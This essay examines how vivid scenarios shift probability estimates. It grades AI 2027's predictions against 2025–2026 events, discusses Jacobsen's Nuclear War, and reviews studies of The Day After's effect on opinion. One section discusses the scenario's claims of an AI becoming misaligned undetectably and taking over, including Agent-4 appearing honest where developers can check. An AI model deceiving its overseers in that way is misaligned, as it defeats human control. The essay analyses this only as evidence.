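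*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) describes an exercise in which experts judged whether Canada would break up, which was an open question at the time because of Quebec's separatist movement. The experts first divided their probabilities among a few outcomes, and the totals came to 100 percent, as they should. They then gave probabilities to more specific futures that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. The average total rose to 158 percent overall and 209 percent among the foxes.

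Caplan (2006), in *Mind Wide Open*, quotes Tetlock's explanation that "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", so it takes more and more effort to keep the other possibilities in mind. An expert who imagined Alberta drifting towards the United States raised the probability of that outcome without lowering the others enough to keep the total at 100%. Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that the effect was larger for experts than for people working outside their field, for scenarios of change than for ones in which things stayed the same, and for scenarios with more detail.

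The experts then had to adjust their numbers to total 100 percent again. Hedgehogs mostly returned to their original forecasts. Foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had given the scenarios, and Collins reports that this made them no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

The totals are better evidence than the loss of accuracy, because a total of 158 percent is wrong whatever happens to Canada. The experts lost accuracy because they had raised the probability of events that didn't occur. In 1995 Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for sovereignty, and if it had done so, some of those raised probabilities might have looked justified. LeCompte calls the evidence that scenario exercises reduce accuracy "limited".

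Scenario training slightly improved accuracy in the forecasting tournament, which also seems to conflict with these results. But that course taught people to avoid giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent, the mistake Tetlock's experts made. Imagining many futures may do little harm if the forecaster then checks the total.

### When a story should change an estimate

Scenario writers have a good answer to much of this research, which is that readers should raise their estimates of the risk when a story shows them a route to disaster they had missed.

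A forecaster in Istanbul might put the chance of a break in US-Soviet relations at 0.14 percent because no likely cause comes to mind. Someone then mentions Poland, and the forecaster decides that a Soviet invasion has a 1 percent chance and would lead to a break 40 percent of the time. The chance of both is therefore 0.4 percent. If the original estimate covered only other causes, the total chance of a break is now about 0.54 percent. The higher estimate is consistent with the laws of probability because the forecaster has learned of a cause the first estimate left out.

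This may be what happened in Istanbul. Each forecaster saw only one of the two questions, so no one rated the narrower event likelier than the broader one. The two groups' averages can't both be right, but the people who weren't told about Poland may have guessed too low. Tversky and Kahneman partly recognise this difference, since they use the word "fallacy" only when the same person compares the two events directly. Less obvious causes have a larger effect, which also fits the idea that people had overlooked something.

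It can't explain the Linda problem, where everyone saw both statements at once, or Carroll's election result. The students who imagined Carter winning learned nothing about him that the others didn't know, and American adults had already heard that either candidate might win. The two groups still gave different estimates, so at least one had changed its estimate for no good reason.

To check whether readers have learned from a scenario or made an error, one could ask them how likely the whole story is and how likely its outcome is by any route. The second probability must be at least as high as the first. A reader who puts Jacobsen's sequence at 2 percent and nuclear war in general at 1 percent has made the same mistake as the students in the Linda problem. Readers who now think an outcome is likelier should also be able to say which other outcomes they think are less likely, which Tetlock's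 experts could not do.

Passing these checks would show only that a reader's estimates are consistent. An experiment could go further by giving some people one plain sentence, such as "American missiles fired at North Korea would have to fly over Russia, whose satellites might mistake them for an attack", and others the full story. If the sentence raised estimates as much as the story did, readers were probably responding to the possible cause of war that both described. If the story raised them much more, either its details contained further evidence or its vividness influenced readers. Testing a story about a cause that readers already knew well would help to distinguish these two explanations, because it should hardly change their estimates unless it contained new evidence.

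Someone could write an equally vivid account in which the same alarm ends harmlessly. If readers of the disaster raised their estimates of the risk and readers of the harmless version lowered theirs, the difference would come from the ending the author chose, since both versions contain the same facts about missiles and satellites.

### What a good story is evidence for

Tversky and Kahneman write that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set bounds on its probability, but that using them as the main way to estimate probabilities "can be highly misleading". This is partly because a story is much better suited to an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, than to one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan's failure. Readers of a single scenario may therefore overestimate the probability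 of the route it describes and underestimate that of all the routes nobody has written about. For the same reason, a reader of *AI 2040* might think the agreement between Washington and Beijing more robust than it is, because each step follows sensibly from the last and the many small ways the agreement could collapse are not described in the same detail.

A scenario can be good evidence that a coherent route to an outcome exists, which is enough to answer anyone who calls the outcome impossible. It can also reveal a gap in a safeguard. For example, Minuteman missiles fired at North Korea would fly over Russia. That is a weakness in any plan to use them there, however unlikely such a war may be, and fixing it doesn't require agreement on a probability.

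Estimating how likely the outcome is requires evidence from outside the story. For a false alarm, this might include how many alarms there have been, how far each got and who stopped it. For interceptors, it includes test results, and for AI, measurements of what successive models can do. Sarma and colleagues recommend organising forecasts around conditional questions, such as how an expected date would change under a different policy. A scenario readily provides such questions, because each step can become a question about what would happen given the steps before it. People can then look for evidence on each question separately.

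Even with good answers to all those questions, readers would know only the probability of the story. By the conjunction rule, the outcome is at least that probable, since it happens whenever the story does. But for a story with as many details as *Nuclear War* or *AI 2027*, this minimum is so close to zero that it gives readers almost no help in deciding how worried to be.

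## Checking scenarios against what happened

Events can provide some of the outside evidence that readers of a scenario need, if the scenario contains claims that could turn out false. *AI 2027* contains many. By the end of 2026 in the story, the stock market has risen 30 percent in a year, 10,000 people have protested against AI in Washington, and OpenBrain's annual revenue is $35 billion. Other claims are harder to check. The AI agents of mid-2025 "struggle to get widespread usage", but readers have to decide for themselves how much usage is widespread.

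Anyone grading AI 2027 has to identify each claim, decide what would count as its coming true, and find data to check it against. They also have to decide which real company to compare with OpenBrain. In the story, OpenBrain is whichever company leads, so graders have tended to use OpenAI's finances for 2025 and Anthropic's for 2026. This is faithful to the story, but it also means the story is credited with the results of whichever company has done best.

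*AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project run by a consultant in Hamburg, divided the story into 53 predictions. Each has a page with the original claim, the evidence for and against it, and what would change its status. In April 2026 the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as too early to test. The consultant counted 27 of the 53, or 51 percent, as on track or better. Excluding the 22 that were emerging or too early to test, the share would be 27 of 31, or 87 percent.

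### The pace of progress

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the pace of real events with the pace in their scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each quantity a "pace of progress" multiplier. A score of 1 means the quantity is changing as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

The simplest way to calculate a multiplier is to divide the time the story took to reach some level by the time it actually took. When the story came out in early April 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. The leading company in the story reaches $500 billion in June, about two months later, while OpenAI reached it in October, about six months later. The multiplier is therefore 2/6, or 0.33.

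Lifland later gave the score for valuation as 44 percent. Rounding to whole months could explain the difference. The score is 28 percent if the scenario's date is 1 June and OpenAI reached the valuation on 31 October, and 49 percent if the dates are 30 June and 1 October. A multiplier like this, based on the first few months of a forecast, is bound to be this imprecise.

| Quantity | In the story | What happened by the end of 2025 |
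|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| Computing power | Rapid growth, with ever larger training runs | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than one from February 2025 |
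| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Depends on the curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65 percent of the story's pace. They averaged the predictions within each category, then across categories, so that computing power would not count for almost half of the result. This was sensible, since seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown roughly as expected. A simple average of the 15 gives a more flattering 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent.

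The last row of the table has two scores because the authors had published a mistaken graph alongside their model. Measured progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph. Readers who relied on the website in April 2025 have good reason to use the lower score.

Even the score of 1.04 is a poor guide to 2027, because the curve behind it starts gently and then steepens sharply. The AI Futures Project expected task length to reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In October 2026, Todd thought AI was on track for about six hours by then, as he wrote in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That is a twentieth of the predicted length, assuming a 40-hour working week, although AI had kept up with the curve the year before.

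The team also scored "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts considered this the most important part of the forecast and pointed out that it scored only 17 percent. Lifland, replying to the post, said the figure meant that progress was 17 percent slower than predicted, which is a very different result. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. The team wrote the story before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Kokotajlo's explanation is reasonable, but a lower starting point still matters, because the takeoff in the story begins once AI is doing much of the research.

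The authors then used the overall multiplier to move the story's dates. January 2027, when the takeoff begins, is 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end from December 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

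This calculation assumes that the scenario is right about the events and wrong only about their speed. If AI research turned out to need something the scenario leaves out, we could not tell from the multiplier until progress stalled.

By July 2026 the authors had raised their estimate to about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. By then the authors had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor coding score. AI progress had sped up in 2026, but some of the improvement since February may come from the change in what they measured.

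### Grading the rest of the plot

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their descriptions of 2025 to be accurate. As predicted, AI agents that could book a trip appeared but struggled to find users, while coding agents became popular. They counted OpenBrain's lead of 3 to 9 months as a miss, because the real American companies were within about 2 months of one another. They also acknowledged some easy hits, such as a passage on how companies train a model to follow a written set of principles, which was already true when they published it.

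Some readers thought the authors had graded themselves too generously. The authors wrote that AI's ability to help make biological weapons "seems on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to stricter safety levels. A commenter on the post objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out needing the stricter level, and that OpenAI had said it expected future models to reach the higher one. Both companies were taking precautions, which is weaker evidence than a demonstrated ability. People grading their own stories tend to resolve such doubts in their own favour, even when they try to be fair.

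AI 2027's descriptions of 2026 have had mixed results. Its authors were pleased with the chapter on early 2026, which is about AI automating coding. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", looked wrong, since by August there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. Their largest error was about how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They suspect the survey was a poor measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

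### Later dates, then earlier ones

The authors' forecasts changed while they were grading the old one. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029, and in February Lifland's was in the early 2030s. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The press treated the new dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

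In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates earlier again, and Kokotajlo's median became mid-2028. One reason was new measurements, which led Kokotajlo to think that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also reduced the length of task he assumed an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change in judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

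In August, Kokotajlo estimated the date in three ways and got nearly the same answer from each, which made him slightly more confident. He also tried slowing the timeline of *AI 2027* to 75 percent speed, which put the arrival of an automated coder in mid-2027, but this moved his forecast only one month earlier. At that point he gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Such an AI would be good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

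The team changed its mind within three months. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress to about 1.7 times its past rate, a level the story reaches five months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of this speedup at less than 4 percent. He had apparently missed the same thing in all three of his August methods, so their agreement was a poor reason for confidence.

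### The evidence for the November update

Their main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year on a combined index of many tests until October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then, which they estimated as 1.9 times the earlier rate. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which added to the original rate of 1 gives the figure of 1.7.

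Both inputs are uncertain. METR's estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the tests were. Most of the tests had clear goals and answers that a computer could check, so the index may overstate progress on the vaguer parts of research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at about 1.2 instead of 1.7, and the five-month lead over the story would shrink or disappear.

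Outsiders also can't check much of the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The removed material included their reasons for thinking that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and researchers who saw the evidence take the acceleration seriously. But the study covers one company, and several of the other methods in the November update also use Anthropic's figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

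The next check may be harder. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

### Better on machines than on society

MIT Technology Review checked *AI 2027* in December 2026 and found it broadly right about what AI can do but weaker on how society would respond. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026), the magazine rated the story well on coding, hacking, data centre spending and AI's electricity use. But the 30 percent stock market rise and the 10,000-person protest in Washington that the story predicted had not happened. Johannes Haus, who tracks 66 claims from the story, had put overall progress at about 70 percent of the predicted pace until METR's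 study came out.

*AI 2027 Tracker*, run by a consultant, had found a different pattern in April, with most predicted capabilities behind the scenario's schedule and security developments ahead of it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of unknown software flaws, which the consultant, going by the scenario, had not expected until Agent-2 in early 2027. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because AI improved quickly between April and December, and the magazine counted hacking as a capability whereas the consultant counted it as a risk.

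The revenue forecast was too low, whereas the stock market forecast was too high. Todd reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, against $38 billion for the leading company in the story. Businesses were therefore buying AI faster than the authors expected, but James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute told the magazine that the promised productivity gains had not materialised.

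This mixture is roughly what some of the story's critics would predict. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that regulation and other bottlenecks will slow the effects of AI on society, however capable the models become. The story's missed predictions about society give their view some support, but the evidence is inconclusive because the largest social changes in the story come after 2026.

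Forecasters who expected slower technical progress have done worse than the story. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

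Some people still expect events to diverge from *AI 2027* soon. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical programmer predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not outperform most coders or AI researchers, and would not substantially speed up software projects. An *AI 2027* author replied in the comments that he agreed with most of the list as a median forecast, since he had expected slower progress than the story describes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, gives a 26 percent chance that automated research will produce a "fast year" for AI by the end of 2027. The *AI 2027* team now thinks a superhuman AI researcher is likely by then. Next year will favour one forecast or the other, although a single outcome can't show that a 26 percent chance was wrong.

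### One famous success

*AI 2027* calls Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* "surprisingly successful". More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on AI chip exports. He also foresaw that models would work through problems step by step, and that developers would get better answers by using more computing power per problem.

Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo's essay predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The essay also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not appear. Kokotajlo expected a technical milestone too late and was too pessimistic about a social effect. Forecasters of the past 18 months made similar errors,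 and *AI 2027* was also too pessimistic about social effects.

This is a striking record for an essay written in 2021, but it covers only the most memorable predictions. Calculating a success rate would require listing every claim in the essay before looking at the results, including the vague claims and those that were already likely. Some of the correct predictions may also have come more from Kokotajlo's knowledge of AI than from writing year by year. A colleague who knew as much might have done equally well with a list of predictions.

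Judging the method by the 2021 essay also introduces selection bias, because few people would remember the essay if it had done badly. Suppose 20 people each write a history of the next five years, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking prophetic by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Kokotajlo's predictions were specific enough that luck is an unlikely explanation for all of them, but his success is weak evidence of how well the method works for other people. The histories that others wrote for the AI Impacts workshop that year would be a fairer test.

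Other forecasts have done less well. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades a 2024 essay that also expected human-level AI by 2027. Of the essay's eight main predictions, three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. An older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing power, according to a review by Alexander that a reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quoted. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent.

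*AI 2027* avoids part of the selection problem because people began checking it soon after it came out, before anyone knew how accurate it would be. An early check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that on 3 October an AI passed the computer-use score that the story gave for August 2025. If the story had gone badly wrong, the same people would probably have reported that too.

### From a coding score to a takeover

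The most important claims in *AI 2027* are that AI will become misaligned without anyone being able to prove it, and that it will then take over. Nobody can check these claims yet. Whether the scenario's correct early predictions make them more believable depends on whether people who reject them expected the same events in 2025 and 2026.

Many of those people expected much the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that someone can predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still think powerful AI is far away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Suppose a reader gives a 10 percent chance to the view that AI will take over. If that view made the early hits 90 percent likely and the other views made them 80 percent likely, the hits should raise the reader's estimate only to about 11 percent. Lifland thinks careful observers will find better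 evidence to distinguish the views before AI becomes extremely capable, but he worries that people won't adjust their views because the evidence may not be obvious.

The correct predictions matter more to readers who rejected the scenario because they expected AI to improve slowly. A takeover in 2027 or soon after requires AI to become powerful quickly, to be misaligned, and to defeat human attempts to control it. If the early evidence doubles a reader's estimate of the first condition, for example from 30 to 60 percent, and leaves the others unchanged, the estimated probability of all three doubles too. A reader who thought the second and third conditions almost impossible would still have little reason to worry. Evidence about those two has to come from studying how AI systems behave, which coding scores and revenue figures don't measure.

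AI 2027 relied mainly on existing trends only up to the end of 2026, so its early correct predictions are good evidence that those trends continued, but weaker evidence for its predictions about what a superhuman AI would want.

Even in 2027, observers may not be able to tell whether the scenario is coming true. Agent-4 appears honest in the areas its developers can check, so for most of the year outsiders would see an obedient and very useful AI, as they would if alignment had worked. Most of the decisive events also happen inside one company. MIT Technology Review warned that companies may stop releasing their best models if they find them more valuable for their own research than as products, and that this check could be the last one possible.

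### Testing a nuclear scenario in parts

Nobody can measure how quickly events are following Jacobsen's *Nuclear War*, because the story isn't set in a particular year. Her world looks exactly like ours until North Korea launches the missile, so another year without nuclear war is no evidence against her account of how one would unfold.

Researchers can test some parts of a scenario separately. They can use the record of interceptor tests to help judge whether four interceptors would all miss, and physicists can calculate how long a missile takes to cross Russia.

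Past false alarms are the closest thing to a test of how people behave, and the known ones ended without a launch. Suppose historians agreed that there had been ten serious ones. If each had a 1 percent chance of leading to a launch, all ten would end harmlessly about 90 percent of the time. If each had a 10 percent chance, all ten would still end harmlessly about 35 percent of the time. The record therefore makes a very high risk unlikely, but it can't distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 10 percent risk. Also, the false alarm in Jacobsen's story comes during a nuclear war, and none of the real ones did.

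## What The Day After did to American opinion

The best-studied example of a scenario changing people's minds is *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, while *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts it at over 80 million. About 39 million homes tuned in, or 46 percent of those with a television, which implies about 2.1 viewers per home for the lower estimate and 2.6 for the higher.

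The film, directed by Nicholas Meyer, follows a Kansas City doctor, a farming family preparing for a wedding, and some airmen from a missile base. A crisis in Germany worsens in the background until both sides launch nuclear missiles. Afterwards, people die of burns and radiation sickness. The government tells farmers to scrape the contaminated soil off their fields, and the farmers scoff at the advice.

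Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive who had the idea for the film, wanted it to stay out of the president's bunker and the war rooms, where much of Jacobsen's story takes place. The film-makers also gave up the Pentagon's help because the Pentagon wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union. The film therefore showed viewers a lot about what a nuclear war would do but little about how one might start, so it gave them no obvious reason to think one more likely.

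### The argument before the broadcast

ABC called the film apolitical, but Meyer told journalists that the network was spending millions to "call Ronald Reagan a liar". Officials in Reagan's administration had been arguing that people could survive a nuclear war. One of them, Thomas K. Jones, had said that with enough shovels to dig shelters, "everyone is going to make it".

Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, obtained advance copies of the film, organised viewing parties, prepared discussion kits and set up telephone lines. One campaigner told the *New York Times* that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives wanted equal airtime for supporters of deterrence. In a memo published by the Reagan Library (2022), an official who had seen the film warned against complaining about its technical quality, because this would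 look like quibbling given the film's impact. The official also asked permission to send the *Wall Street Journal* an already drafted article that would steer conservative critics towards better arguments.

Psychiatrists, paediatricians and ABC itself warned that the film might disturb people. *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency increased its staffing to deal with the psychological effects. Viewers therefore expected to be upset, and people who never watched had been hearing about the film for weeks.

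The publicity complicated the research, but researchers knew when the film would air, so they could question people before and after the broadcast. Viewers were also easy to find, because between a third and almost half of all Americans watched. A book's readers are harder to study this way, because they start it on different days over months or years and nobody knows in advance who they will be.

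### More attention and bleaker expectations

The film and its publicity made nuclear war more salient. Fiske, who reviewed dozens of studies of the film, found that people consistently reported thinking about nuclear war more. The effect faded after several weeks. Fiske attributes the increase to the media coverage as a whole, not to the film itself, because people who hadn't watched reported it too. A panel survey by the political scientists Feldman and Sigelman found that salience rose most among less-educated viewers, and that people thought about nuclear war more if they had read newspaper articles about it or talked about it with others.

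*The Day After* seems to have brought nuclear war to mind more easily without making it matter more to viewers. For *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, Miller and Quarles (1984) interviewed adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, by telephone. Watching the film made people more likely to name a nuclear issue as a main concern. But when the interviewers asked them to compare nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad, viewers gave it no more importance than non-viewers did.

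Fiske reports that Feldman and Sigelman, among other researchers, found that people were also more pessimistic after the film about shelters, medical care, food and their own chances of surviving a nuclear war. The film was about the aftermath of such a war, so it is unsurprising that people learned something about that subject.

The emotional effect was strong but seems to have been brief. Daniel and colleagues recruited 37 volunteers, about half of them at a Unitarian church, and measured their anxiety on a standard scale from 20 to 80. The average rose from 41 just before the film to 55 just after. Nineteen volunteers filled in the form again three days later, and their average had returned to about its starting level. The recovery is less certain than the rise, because the most upset people may have been the least willing to continue. One man who dropped out had written "drained" on his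 questionnaire. In an older experiment they cite, a film about woodworking accidents raised men's anxiety by 14 points, compared with 11 for the men who watched *The Day After*.

Commentators had worried most about children. Chavez, Hamilton and Keilin (1986) argued in *The Day After* that researchers should expect children's nuclear fears to differ with age. Overpeck quotes some children who said they would rather die than live through a nuclear war and others who asked, "When is it supposed to be scary?" Telephone hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

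### No shift on policy

Fiske cites 14 papers and press reports, and none of them found that the film had changed what people wanted the government to do about nuclear weapons. For one of them, *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams 1984), interviewers telephoned people across the country on the night of the broadcast, reaching 510 before the film and 418 after it. Support for a mutual freeze and opposition to unilateral disarmament did not change, and people thought nuclear war no more likely than before. Samples of this size could easily miss a shift of less than about five percentage points, which is four million people in an audience of 80 million. But they would have detected the mass change of opinion that freeze campaigners hoped for and conservatives feared.

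The only clear change favoured Reagan. Interviewers asked whether he or Walter Mondale, a Democrat running to replace him, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. The share who refused to name either rose from 47 to 58 percent. Crossen and colleagues call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, in which people support their leader when they feel threatened.

That gap is too large to attribute to chance, but it may have other causes. People who answer the telephone late on a Sunday may differ from those who answer earlier, even after researchers adjust for age, education, sex and party. ABC also followed the film with a live programme, which opened with Secretary of State George Shultz saying in an interview that the administration was committed to reducing nuclear weapons. Viewers who kept watching had therefore heard the government's reply before an interviewer rang.

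Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, offer a good explanation of why opinion on policy didn't shift. The students' views on arms control depended partly on whether they trusted Soviet intentions and whether they thought nuclear superiority mattered, and the film didn't address either question. A viewer who believed that a large arsenal prevents nuclear war could see the destruction of Kansas City as a reason to keep one.

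Overpeck recounts that two families interviewed on television reacted in much this way. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda, while the Bartons, who supported a freeze, thought it would wake up complacent people. Both families thought the film opposed deterrence, and neither changed its mind. Support for a freeze also had limited room to grow, since most Americans already favoured one.

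In 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a series with the opposite politics, which changed opinion no more than *The Day After* had. It depicts a Soviet occupation of the United States in which the troops travel under a United Nations flag. According to EPPC (1987), a conservative think tank in Washington, Adams questioned people before the series and then questioned those who had watched it again afterwards. Forty-nine percent thought the United Nations was doing a good job before the series, and 50 percent of the viewers thought so afterwards. The share who said the United States spent too much on its military fell from 45 to 42 percent.

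### More willing to act, less hopeful

In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) argue that polls about government policy missed much of the film's effect. They surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war through their own political actions, thought themselves less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive. Yet more of them intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

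It is odd for efficacy to fall while intentions rise, because Fiske found that a strong sense of efficacy is one of the main differences between antinuclear activists and other people. Perhaps frightened people want to act but doubt that it will help, in which case many would not act on their intentions.

The evidence about behaviour is consistent with this. Crossen and colleagues looked for a surge of calls and letters to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not started a new movement. Fiske reports that people did call a toll-free number and contact Physicians for Social Responsibility, which campaigned against nuclear weapons, but mainly to ask for information.

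The White House received so many calls that, according to Overpeck, the switchboard needed a day to count them. These calls are weak evidence of public opinion because staff followed a script, telling callers that nothing was more important to the president than preventing nuclear war and then asking whether he was "on the right track" in trying to reduce the number of weapons (Reagan Library, *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)*, 1983).

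Fear may also affect different people in opposite ways. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, describes a separate experiment in which frightening messages made women more politically active and men less so. An average across both groups could show almost no effect even though the messages had changed how active each group was.

### Why the studies disagree

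The same dissertation reports no effect from seeing *The Day After*, which seems to contradict Schofield and Pavelchak. Much of the disagreement comes from what happened to people who didn't watch.

| Study | People questioned | Viewers | Non-viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Quarles | 92 adults before the film, 232 after | Likelier to name a nuclear issue as a main concern | Less likely to do so |
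| Nelson and Slem | 370 students, 8 days before and 10 days after | More anxious, and more convinced of nuclear war's harmful effects | No significant change |
| Schofield and Pavelchak | Households, 2 weeks before and again afterwards | Less hopeful; larger rise in intention to act | Many of the same changes |
| Steyaert (1985) | 63 students before and after, plus 316 non-viewers | More negative about nuclear weapons | More favourable to nuclear warfare |

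If the publicity made everyone gloomier, a researcher who compares viewers with non-viewers will find no difference and conclude that the film had no effect. A researcher who compares the same people before and after will find a large change and may attribute to the film what the magazine covers caused. Both measurements can be correct, because the first estimates what the film added to the publicity and the second the effect of everything that happened in those weeks.

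Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet delegation walked out of arms talks in Geneva because the first new American missiles were arriving in West Germany. Anyone surveyed the following week had heard that news too, so it could also have affected their answers. Nelson and Slem can largely rule out the news as the cause of their result, because the students who hadn't seen the film lived through the same events and did not become significantly more anxious.

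Comparing viewers with non-viewers also has a weakness, because people chose whether to watch. According to the dissertation, those who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch. Suppose that before the film, 60 percent of viewers and 50 percent of non-viewers felt they could make a difference, and the film reduced the viewers' figure to 55. A survey taken only afterwards would still find viewers more confident, which could wrongly suggest that the film had encouraged them. Miller and Quarles partly guarded against this by asking people whether they intended to watch. They found that viewers were more likely to discuss nuclear issues because of the kind of people who watched, not because of the film.

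Studies also differed in how small a change they could detect. Fiske's review lists efficacy among the things the film did not affect, and Adams found no change in it either. But Adams compared two different groups of people on a single night, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak questioned the same people again, which removes differences between individuals and makes smaller shifts detectable. However, being asked about nuclear war two weeks earlier may have made those people watch the film, or read about it, more attentively.

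Some results may be flukes. In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert suggests that the coverage made non-viewers think about nuclear war without the film's images to horrify them, which made them more favourable to it. This is possible, but he acknowledges that most other studies found nothing similar, and 63 students is a small sample.

### A public that was already worried

National polls cover a longer period and suggest that the film reached people who were already frightened. Powell averaged responses to questions about whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. The share who said it was reached its highest point of the decade in 1982, at about 40 percent, then slipped to about 39 percent in 1983 and fell to 22.5 percent by 1991. The polls asked about different periods, so the one-point difference isn't meaningful, but there is no sign of a jump after the film.

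The poll series Powell uses to measure worry about nuclear war began only in June 1983, so it can't show whether worry peaked in 1982. In that first poll, 51 percent said they worried "a lot." The figure reached 59 percent in September, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and was 60 percent in early December. The film may have stopped worry from falling back, or caused a rise that faded before the December poll, but two polls eleven weeks apart can't establish either.

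Two other results fit the smaller studies better. In a poll on 8 December, 18 percent named nuclear war as the country's top problem, double the average for the year, although 52 percent named the economy. The share who said they would rather die than survive an all-out nuclear war rose from 53 percent in March 1982 to 63 percent in November 1985. Schofield and Pavelchak had found the same weakening of the wish to survive. The film can't be the only cause of a change over three and a half years, during which Carl Sagan also told the public about nuclear winter.

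### Readers who choose the subject

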